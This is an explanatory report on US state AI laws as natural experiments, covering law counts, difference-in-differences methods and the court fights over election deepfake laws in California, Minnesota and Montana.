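# State AI laws in the United States as natural experiments in regulation

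## How state AI laws came to differ, and how their effects can be measured

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its AI-specific rules come from the states, whose legislatures have passed laws on faked campaign videos, faked nude images, hiring software, face scanning, chatbots and the most capable AI models. States have acted at different times and in different ways, and many have no law on some of these subjects, so a company may have a legal duty in Illinois that it does not have in Indiana.

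These differences between states help researchers study the laws' effects. Ideally, researchers would impose a law on randomly chosen states and compare them with the rest. They cannot do that, but a natural experiment comes close. This is a comparison in which events outside the researcher's control, such as one state passing a law and another not, stand in for random assignment. How close it comes depends on how the laws arose, what they cover and whether they ever took effect.

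### Why the states went first

States write most criminal law, run elections, license doctors and therapists, and police unfair business practices, so complaints about AI in those areas went to state governments. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 on intimate images, but had not acted on comprehensive AI legislation when the 2026 state sessions closed, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026).

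President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws in December 2025. Six months later, state legislators had nevertheless introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). After governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad bills, sponsors returned with narrower ones on particular uses, such as chatbots that talk to children.

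### How many laws there are, and of what kinds

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Brennen (2026), director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counts 109 AI laws enacted by 29 states in 2026 as of July 1, excluding 28 laws on data centers. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 laws, and by the end of that year 46 states had enacted 159. The 2026 total will be higher because some large legislatures were still in session in July. California has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, which Jones (2026) wrote for a technology trade association.

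Other trackers report different totals. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws out of 1,208 bills in 2025, and 99 laws out of 634 bills in 2024. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, analyzed 276 laws from 2023 through 2025. The *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick, lists "200+" in total. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of an AI law. Hayden includes 43 budget laws that fund things like AI degree programs and wildfire forecasting, which few people would call regulation.

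What the laws do matters more here than how many there are. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 into four groups:

| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Puts specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Creates no duties (study groups, permission for road tests) | 27 |
| Binds only public bodies | 22 |

Only about a fifth of the laws, then, impose requirements on AI companies or their business customers. Hayden's figure is lower, at 33 of 276 laws, and those 33 come from 12 states. The memo argues from this that the "patchwork" of conflicting rules is mostly a myth. Jones reports the industry's complaint that firms working across state lines face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards. Both can be right, since 33 laws are few but a national company has to read all of them. The differences are useful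 to researchers, who couldn't compare the states if their laws were all the same.

The most common state AI laws cover synthetic media, or deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered by AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Hayden found 82 such laws in 38 states, covering sexual images, campaign material and commercial use of a person's likeness. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 require a disclosure, and the other three ban certain deepfakes even if they are labeled.

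A smaller group of laws covers automated decision tools, meaning software whose scores, rankings or recommendations decide or help decide matters such as hiring, credit or housing. Hayden counted 24 of these laws in 13 states. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" in 2026 of the broadest version, a general duty to prevent discrimination by algorithm. States still pass narrower rules, including at least six new laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI.

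In 2025, California and New York passed the first two laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. State legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, six in states under Democratic control and eight in states under Republican control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and some protection against self-harm and against sexual content for minors.

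Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the rarest kind of state AI law. Only California, New York and Illinois have them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws require safety frameworks and incident reports.

### States as laboratories

A famous source of the idea that such differences are useful is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required anyone who wanted to make and sell ice to get a certificate from a state commission. Liebmann began building a plant without one, and the New State Ice Company sued to stop him. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann and struck down the requirement. In his dissent, Brandeis called it a happy feature of the federal system that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of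 the country".

Brandeis argued that the Court should sparingly use its power to stop state experiments during a depression that nobody knew how to end. He did not say how to interpret the results. He also assumed that the effects of one state's policy stay inside that state, which is doubtful for software.

The best-known objection is that states have little incentive to experiment. A new policy costs money and may embarrass the politicians who tried it, while every other state can copy a success for free. Each state therefore has reason to wait for another to go first, and the country gets fewer experiments than would be useful. Andrews (2015), describing work by the Stanford political economist Steven Callander, compares the states to companies that will not pay for research their competitors can copy.

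Scholars usually trace this line of criticism to Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). But as Strumpf describes her model in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), it covers politicians whose reward depends on how their policies perform relative to their neighbors', and it doesn't include strategic waiting, which Strumpf adds himself.

Strumpf's model has two regions and two periods. In each period a region chooses between an old policy, whose payoff is known and set at zero, and a new one, whose payoff in region *i* at time *t* is

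π(i,t) = θ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here θ is the policy's lasting value in that region, which nobody observes directly, and ε is luck. A region that tries the new policy in period one sees π, revises its estimate of θ, and keeps the policy in period two only if the estimate is zero or better. Being able to quit makes a trial worthwhile even when the policy initially looks slightly bad, because a failure lasts one period while the benefits of a success continue. But the neighboring region also sees the result. The more closely the two regions' θ values are correlated, the more the neighbor learns without running its own trial, and the stronger its reason to wait. With a high positive correlation, Strumpf finds, a national government that must choose one policy for everybody will experiment more than the regions would on their own. Having more regions also strengthens the incentive to wait. A wider choice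 of untried policies can weaken it, since a region learns more from trying something its neighbor is not trying.

AI looks like a case of high correlation. If a chatbot harms teenagers in Ohio it probably harms them in Oregon. By Strumpf's logic states should have hung back, and the bill counts show that they did not. The part of the argument about copying holds up better. Most of the 14 chatbot laws of 2026 build on the two from 2025, and the Illinois frontier law tracks those of California and New York. (Strumpf mentions an older case: ten states copied a California trade law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.)

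States legislate a great deal even though their incentives to do so are poor. Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken, in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, credit networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which do most of the work of getting new policies enacted. Politicians' ambition may also play a part. *Laboratories of Democracy*, an article in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, presents a model in which local politicians who are building a reputation try a wider range of policies than national ones do, provided that a big success helps them much more than a modest one and that voters cannot easily see how policy is made. Neither account gives much reason to expect clean evidence of the laws' effects, since a group that wants its bill passed, for instance, has no interest in leaving some states without it for comparison.

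### Difference-in-differences

The standard tool for reading a natural experiment of this kind is difference-in-differences: the change in an outcome where a law took effect, minus the change over the same period where it did not. With A for the state that has the law and B for the state that does not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose State A passes a law against scam calls that use cloned voices, and State B does not. The table gives invented figures for complaints per 100,000 residents in each state, for the year before the law and the year after.

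| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law) | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| State B (no law) | 30 | 48 | +18 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts State B's increase in complaints from State A's, which gives 10 − 18 = −8. Had State A followed State B's path, it would have gone from 40 to 58, but it reached only 50. On this reading, the law prevented 8 complaints per 100,000 residents. Someone who looked only at the rise in State A, or only at its higher level than State B after the law, would conclude instead that the law failed.

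The method became famous through a 1994 study in which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. They found no relative loss of jobs in New Jersey. Their setting had three advantages that AI laws seldom offer: each restaurant was in only one state, the wage rose on a known day, and the researchers could ask the same questions on both sides of the border.

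The comparison relies on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the law, the outcome in State A would have changed by as much as it did in State B. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the outcome moved together in the two states in earlier years. There are few earlier years to check for AI, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and many of the harms at issue were rare before then. Legislatures also often act after a scandal or a sudden rise in complaints. If complaints then fall back to their usual level, the fall would look like an effect of the law even though it would have happened anyway. Party politics may be less of a problem than one would expect, at least for AI laws as a whole. Brennen found that by July 2026, 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law that year.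 Party politics is a greater concern for frontier laws, since all three states that have them are Democratic.

The researcher also needs to know when the law took effect, and an AI law may have several possible dates. Governors sign laws that start a year later, legislatures postpone them, and courts block them. Colorado's legislators delayed their broad AI law and then cut it back. In Illinois, the audit requirement for frontier developers does not start until 2028. Companies may change their products as soon as a bill passes, or wait until someone enforces the law. If the researcher picks too late a date, the "before" data will include part of the law's effect, and the estimate will be too small.

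Measuring a law's effect also requires data on the outcome from both places. Many AI laws create their own data, such as audits under a hiring law or incident reports under a frontier AI law. Researchers can use these records to check whether companies comply, but not to estimate what would have happened without the law, because the records exist only where the law applies. The most promising outcomes to study are those that somebody tracks nationwide for other reasons, such as campaign advertising.

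Spillovers distort the estimate most. A spillover is an effect of one state's law on people or companies in other states, and it can make the law look less or more effective than it is. In the invented example, suppose the phone companies respond to State A's law by blocking cloned voices in both states. State B's complaints now rise from 30 to 40 instead of 48, so the estimate is 10 − 10 = 0, and a law that worked in both states seems to have done nothing. Suppose instead that the scammers move to State B, which then gets the 8 complaints that State A avoided. State B's complaints rise from 30 to 56, so the estimate is 10 − 26 = −16, and a law that only moved the problem looks twice as effective as before. The first kind of error is a constant risk because AI companies generally run one product for the whole country. OpenAI has welcomed this kind of spillover. It endorsed the Illinois frontier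 bill and, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, spoke of "reverse federalism", in which a handful of big states agree on a rule and companies end up applying it everywhere.

Last, a study needs enough cases. A million residents of one state are not a million separate tests of its law, because anything else that happens in the state can affect them all at once. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan showed how badly this can mislead researchers by assigning made-up laws to US states at random and running the usual analysis on real wage data. The analysis found a "statistically significant" effect in up to 45% of trials, when the correct rate was 5%. One remedy is to repeat the analysis as if each of the other 49 states had passed the law, and count how often a change at least as large appears. If only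 one state actually passed the law, the strongest possible result is that its change is the largest of the fifty, which would happen by chance one time in fifty. This method also cannot separate the law's effect from that of another law the same state passed at about the same time, and MultiState counts 38 laws, regulations and executive orders on AI in California alone.

### What courts can do to a state AI law

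A large share of state AI laws restrict what people may publish or require them to publish something. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both kinds of law, so judges decide whether many of these natural experiments take place.

When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which generally means that no less restrictive rule would achieve the same goal. Most laws fail this test. A ban on deceptive videos of candidates is likely to face it because the ban singles out speech on one subject. A video also doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals.

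Courts can apply an easier test to compelled disclosure, such as a legal duty to label AI content or provide a safety report. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. It held that a state may compel a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the duty reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The dispute in AI cases is often over whose speech the easier test covers. A chatbot company selling subscriptions resembles the Ohio lawyer, but a state that orders a citizen to label a political parody may have to pass strict scrutiny. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court also refused to apply the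 easier test to notices that California required pregnancy clinics to post about state-provided services, including abortion.

Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It overrides state laws that would impose such liability, with exceptions that include intellectual property. A state can therefore punish the person who makes a deepfake much more easily than the site that carries it. Maryland's election law makes a similar distinction. Officials may ask a court to order the removal of misinformation, but they may not seek such an order against online services that host other people's posts. Section 230 covers material from others, so a company has a weaker claim to protection when its own model generated the text or image.

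Preemption is the rule, based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, that valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that bars states from regulating something. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law. A president cannot displace state law just by announcing a policy, because the power to do so must come from a statute or the Constitution. The Constitution's Commerce Clause separately limits state laws, even where Congress has passed nothing.

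A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while a case about it proceeds. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that a later ruling couldn't repair, and whether blocking the law would be fair and in the public interest. The judge must predict the outcome early, often with limited evidence, and an appeals court may overturn the order. The order may also protect very few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges likely lack the power to block a policy more broadly than is needed to protect the plaintiffs in the case. A state's deepfake law can therefore be unenforceable against one company that sued but in force against everyone else, so coding the state simply as "law" or "no law" would be inaccurate.

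## Court challenges to election deepfake laws in California, Minnesota and Montana

The election deepfake laws in California, Minnesota and Montana differ in whom they regulate and how. California passed one law for online platforms and another for people who post deepfakes. Minnesota made it a crime to share certain deepfakes close to an election. Montana restricts AI-made campaign material and lets candidates complain to a state official. Federal judges have blocked the California and Montana laws, at least for the people who sued, but so far have not blocked Minnesota's.

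The California cases began with a mock campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On September 17 Newsom signed two bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

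### AB 2655 and the duties of platforms

AB 2655 covered platforms with at least a million users in California. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes how the law was meant to work. When a user reported a post, the platform had 36 hours to reply. It had to decide whether the post was "materially deceptive", meaning someone had made or altered it digitally and a reasonable person would take it for a genuine recording. If such a post falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances, and appeared in the 120 days before an election, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report. Some posts outside that period needed a label instead. The platform also had to find and remove copies of posts it had already taken down. The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them.

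The California law let candidates, officials and prosecutors ask a court to order a platform to remove or label a post, but it gave nobody a way to get a wrongly removed post restored. X argued that this would push platforms to remove too much, and Judge John Mendez, who heard the California cases in Sacramento, agreed. He also accepted that platforms could not be expected to know what every candidate had or had not said, and found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026. But X's breakdown of that figure includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law covered as election officials rather than as candidates.

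Mendez ruled on August 5, 2025 that Section 230, a federal law, overrides AB 2655. Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the material came from somebody else. Nobody disputed that X and the video site Rumble provide online services or that their users write the posts, so the remaining question was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers or speakers. Mendez found that it did, because deciding whether to take a post down is a publisher's decision, and adding a label resembles editing by changing how the post appears. The reporting system depended on the removal and labeling duties, so Section 230 overrode it too.

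He gave a second reason for striking down the reporting system. Another part of Section 230 protects companies that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material, but under AB 2655 the state could sue a platform whose reporting tool it found inadequate. This reason looks weaker than the first, because the provision protects "any action taken" to offer such tools, while California would have sued over a tool that was missing or poor.

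The ruling should not have surprised the legislature. The state senate's own judiciary committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

On August 20 Mendez permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. Three creators who had challenged AB 2655 on free speech grounds remained in the case: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert. California then agreed not to enforce it against any online service provider that Section 230 covers, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Because of that agreement, Mendez never decided whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment.

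### California's appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138). The state concedes two of the three parts of the Section 230 test and disputes only whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers.

The state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice. Once a user reports a deepfake that meets the law's definition, the platform must remove or label it, whatever the platform thinks of it. X answers that the platform still has to decide whether the post meets the definition, and risks a lawsuit if it gets that wrong. The state's argument would also, oddly, allow a state to avoid Section 230 by making its rule more rigid.

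California also argues that platforms can wait for reports and need not search for deepfakes. That is true of most of the law, but the duty to find copies of removed posts seems to require searching. X also points to earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that applied Section 230 to removing and editing posts as well as monitoring them.

Finally, the state argues that a platform would face a court order for breaking a statute, not for a publishing decision. X replies that this reasoning would apply to any statute, leaving Section 230 to protect platforms from almost nothing. The Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to statutory claims, including claims under federal child pornography laws.

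Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group that represents Rumble and The Babylon Bee, also asks the court for a broader ruling that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, the creators and Rumble argue that California never proved that the content it targets "has ever deceived a single voter". This claim is awkward for the creators because, in the case against AB 2839, the same judge found that ordinary people had mistaken the creators' satire for the real thing and that the law therefore covered it.

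California filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers answered on March 11. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's list of filings shows nothing later, including no decision. The challengers' listed issues all concern AB 2655. But a ruling on the First Amendment could affect other laws, because Ninth Circuit decisions bind the federal trial courts in nine states, including Montana and Hawaii.

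### AB 2839 and the people who post

AB 2839 imposed duties on speakers. It took effect when Newsom signed it and lasted fifteen days. On October 2, 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a preliminary injunction because the law did not use the least restrictive means. On August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the same court made the injunction permanent for the three creators.

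The law banned materially deceptive audio or video that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such a fake could seek damages, even from a person who had only reposted it. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and anyone could post parody, as long as the post carried a disclaimer.

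Both sides agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied. Mendez found that the law singled out speech on certain topics and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than people like Kohls. It also punished a fake that would hurt a candidate but allowed one that would help, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

California argued that AB 2839 fell within two long-standing exceptions to free speech protection, defamation and fraud. Mendez found that it reached well beyond both. Only someone harmed by a statement can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any recipient of a deepfake sue over harm that was merely likely. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that supported the state, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

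Mendez did agree with the state that political deepfakes can mislead voters and damage trust in elections, and that California has a compelling interest in preventing this. One of his examples was the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice resembling President Biden's encouraged people not to vote.

#### Why the law was too broad

Mendez found that the law was not narrowly tailored. He pointed out that people can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He also suggested that California could ban only false speech that actually interferes with or intimidates voters, limit the law to checkable claims about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates harmed by a fake sue.

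Much of the remaining dispute was about counter-speech, the principle that the remedy for false speech is more speech. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to correct. The creators' expert replied that Community Notes, which let X users attach corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok were already in use and could work at large scale. Mendez sided with the creators because California had the burden of proof and had not shown that these methods would fail.

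That conclusion follows from the legal test but rests on little evidence. A correction tool can be popular without reaching people before they vote. Community Notes also would not have helped anyone who got the New Hampshire robocall, because a phone call has no post to attach a note to. Another state with better evidence, such as data on how many viewers of a fake ever see its correction, might do better on this point than California did.

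#### Why labels spoil parody

California mainly argued that the law did not threaten satirists, because they could label their work as parody and obvious parody did not count as deceptive. But in 2024 the state told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. In 2025 it argued that the law did not cover the creators' humor, yet its lawyer took no position when Mendez asked about the Harris video itself. Mendez treated that answer as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. As a further example, he said an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose the candidate some votes and win others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was "likely to harm" the candidate's prospects.

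The required label read "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" and had to be so large that it would often have filled the entire screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California argued that courts judge campaign finance disclosure rules by a more lenient standard, but he held that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes satirists add words to their own work.

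A required label could weaken satire even if its text were small. Deadpan satire depends on the audience noticing for themselves that something is off, which is harder to do after reading a notice at the start. But Kohls's video reached millions of people with the word "parody" in its title, so a label doesn't ruin every joke. The stronger objection is that the law would dictate the wording and size of a label that Kohls had chosen for himself.

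California offered to drop the size requirement. Mendez replied that this would be backwards, because the law would then require labels on parody but not on some fakes made to deceive. He did not rule on whether a state could require a small, plain label on all deceptive political media, an important question because most states with election deepfake laws rely on disclosure.

### *United States v. Alvarez* and the protection of lies

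An underlying question is whether the Constitution protects deliberate fakes at all. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that California described the deepfakes covered by AB 2655 as unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms". The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Federal law made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, but the six justices disagreed on why. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, required the government to show that the ban was necessary. He found that it could not, because people had already exposed and ridiculed Alvarez and a public database of medal winners would catch other impostors. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by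 Justice Elena Kagan, applied a milder test, weighing the law's benefits against its harm to speech. He noted that most valid laws against lying, such as those on fraud and perjury, are limited in some way to lies that cause harm. He thought Congress could write a narrower law about medals.

States can therefore read *Alvarez* in two ways. On the strict reading, political lies are almost fully protected, and a deepfake ban must survive the hardest test. On the milder reading, a state may punish a lie if it ties the punishment closely enough to a real harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California followed the strict reading when it held that intent to deceive and manipulate voters was not enough. It also cited Breyer's opinion against the state, noting that fraud requires reliance and injury.

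The choice makes little difference for some fakes. The New Hampshire robocalls were meant to keep people from voting, which is a specific harm, so a law aimed at such calls would probably survive a court challenge under either reading. The Harris parody would be protected under either reading because its maker labeled it and its script is absurd.

A realistic, unlabeled video of a candidate taking a bribe, released two days before an election, would be a harder case. The strict reading would require the state to prove that denials and fact-checks would not be enough. The state would have a better argument than the government had in *Alvarez*, since no database can show that a private meeting never took place, and a defamation case would finish long after the vote. Under the milder reading, a ban that requires proof of knowledge and likely harm could well survive. But Breyer himself warned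 that prosecutions over political lies are especially dangerous, because a prosecution can also change the result of an election.

Deepfakes are also arguably worse than ordinary lies. Alvarez lied in his own voice, and his listeners could decide how far to trust him. The maker of a deepfake makes someone else appear to say something and offers what looks like proof. That is closer to forgery or impersonation, which states have long been able to punish. The comparison works best for a law that covers only convincing fakes of real people. It would not have saved AB 2839, which also covered altered images of ballots and voting machines.

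In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that Breyer's milder test does not govern political lies. It applied strict scrutiny and struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions. The decision binds the judge hearing the challenges to Minnesota's deepfake ban.

### Minnesota's criminal ban

Minnesota passed its ban in 2023 and amended it the next year. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or a party's nominating convention if the person sharing it knows it is a deepfake and intends to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election.

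Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, also challenged this law. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She held that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. His videos carried a parody label, so she reasoned that they would not deceive anyone. She rejected Franson's request because Franson had waited too long to make it.

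Kohls, who labels his satirical videos, could challenge the law in California but not in Minnesota. California's AB 2839 required a label with wording and a text size set by the state, so his own label did not protect him. Minnesota's ban did not cover his labeled videos, so he faced no risk of prosecution and had no standing to sue. That leaves open whether the Minnesota ban is constitutional when applied to people who post unlabeled fakes.

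On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of Franson's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Franson's 16-month wait after the law passed undercut the "sense of urgency" that such a request normally carries. The delay bears only on emergency relief, not on whether the law is constitutional, so she could still win the case.

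X Corp. brought its own challenge in 2025, asking Provinzino to declare that Section 230 overrides the ban. She rejected the claim on December 2, again for lack of standing. The ban applies only to someone who shares a deepfake with the intent to hurt a candidate or sway an election. X had offered no evidence that it ever does this, as its lawyer admitted in court. X says it is indifferent to why its users post deepfakes and mostly leaves it to users to correct them.

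Provinzino based her ruling on the wording of Minnesota's ban, which seems to leave most platforms out. She did not say that Section 230 permits the ban. AB 2655 was very different because it named platforms and gave them deadlines. A state that wants to avoid Section 230 could follow Minnesota's wording, but a law that requires proof of intent does little to get a fake taken down.

Neither Minnesota ruling decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. X's free speech claim is still pending, and as of June 2026, Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*, a running list of developments, showed none after the December ruling. Minnesota's ban has an advantage over AB 2839 in that prosecutors must prove knowledge and intent. But the penalty is criminal, and almost everyone who posts about politics shortly before an election intends to "influence" it. Because *281 Care Committee* is binding precedent,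 the state would probably struggle to defend the ban if a suitable challenger appeared in time.

### Montana's complaints over altered flyers

Montana's SB 25 of 2025 restricts certain AI-made political communications in the 60 days before voting begins, with civil and criminal penalties and an exemption for satire and parody. It requires disclosures on deepfake campaign material, according to *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026), so it is closer to the disclosure rules that most states have than either California law is.

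The dispute was over printed flyers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel. The committee used AI to alter photos of state legislators. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some flyers showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, as a comment on bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a reference to the candidate's support for a higher gas tax.

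Three candidates filed complaints with Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who wrote to the committee that he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply. The committee and Bartel sued on May 6, 2026. On August 20, the day before the hearing on their request for an injunction, the commissioner declared that the flyers, which included a picture of money coming out of a gas pump, were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) suggests that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. The institute represents the committee, so it has an interest in that interpretation. But the dates support its objection to the delay, because the state took about four months to decide that the flyers were satire, and the primary was over by then.

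Judge Susan Watters issued the injunction on September 16. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarizes her reasoning. She found that the committee had standing and that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute. She applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. Watters thus reasoned as Mendez did, though her ruling is only preliminary.

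Her reasoning puts other states' disclosure laws at some risk. Montana's law exempted satire without requiring the very large label that contributed to AB 2839's defeat, and it still failed. The exemption did not stop opponents from filing complaints, and a committee that receives a regulator's letter during a campaign may well drop its flyers. These flyers were an easy case for the challengers, so a state could still argue that it may require a label on a fake that nobody could call satire.

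Watters cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* in limiting the injunction to the committee and Bartel, so it did not protect their opponents. The committee and Bartel could run the AI ads they had planned for the general election, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

Hawaii's law appears to have been struck down, as AB 2839 was. A federal court there ruled in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on January 30, 2026. Alliance Defending Freedom cites that decision and *Kohls v. Bonta* against AB 2655 to argue that states have less restrictive ways to deal with deepfakes.

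### Which designs remain, and who is still bound

The rulings protect different people from each law:

| Law | Ground of the ruling | Protected from state enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Section 230 (on appeal) | X and Rumble by injunction; other platforms by agreement |
| California AB 2839 | First Amendment and vagueness | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
| Minnesota's ban | Standing and delay | Nobody |
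| Montana SB 25 | First Amendment (preliminary) | One committee and its treasurer |

Laws that order platforms to remove or label users' posts are unlikely to survive unless the Ninth Circuit reverses Mendez or Congress changes Section 230. Broad bans on harmful fakes of candidates have also done badly wherever a judge has ruled on the free speech question. These cases leave three narrower designs untested. A state could ban fakes that mislead people about when, where or how to vote, as Mendez suggested. It could let only the candidate harmed by a fake sue over it. Or it could require a short label on paid ads by campaigns and political committees, relying on the courts' greater tolerance of campaign finance disclosure rules. Kohls's case was a poor test of such a label requirement because he is a satirist, not a campaign. Montana's case involved a political committee, but the regulator himself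 called the flyers at issue satire.

Minnesota's ban survives because of who challenged it and when. Someone who plans to post realistic, unlabeled deepfakes before an election and sues soon after a law passes would be a much better challenger than Kohls, Franson or X. Such people may be scarce, since few would want to announce a plan to deceive voters. Montana's regulator made a challenge easier by opening an investigation, which gave his opponents a concrete threat to show the judge. A deepfake law may therefore last longer if officials seldom enforce it.

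The narrow injunctions also make it hard to say where these laws are in force. In October 2026, two committees in the same Montana legislative race could have mailed the same altered photo, and only one would have risked a penalty. In California, the order on AB 2839 binds the attorney general, the secretary of state and those who act with them, but the law also lets private recipients sue. A satirist who was not part of the case could still be sued and would have to raise the First Amendment again, before a judge free to disagree with Mendez.

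## Whether disclosure laws changed AI campaign ads in 2026

The 2026 midterms are the closest thing so far to a test of state election deepfake laws. They were the first national elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads, and 31 states had such laws by the time people voted. Most of the AI ads that researchers found carried no label, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether labels were more common in states that require them.

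### Which states had rules

Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes outright, and 28 other states require a disclosure. California and Texas passed their first election deepfake laws in 2019, but most states acted in 2024 or later, according to the Kansas Press Association. Kansas and Missouri are among the 19 states without a rule. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that a Kansas bill to create one stalled in 2024 and that Missouri bills failed in 2025 and 2026.

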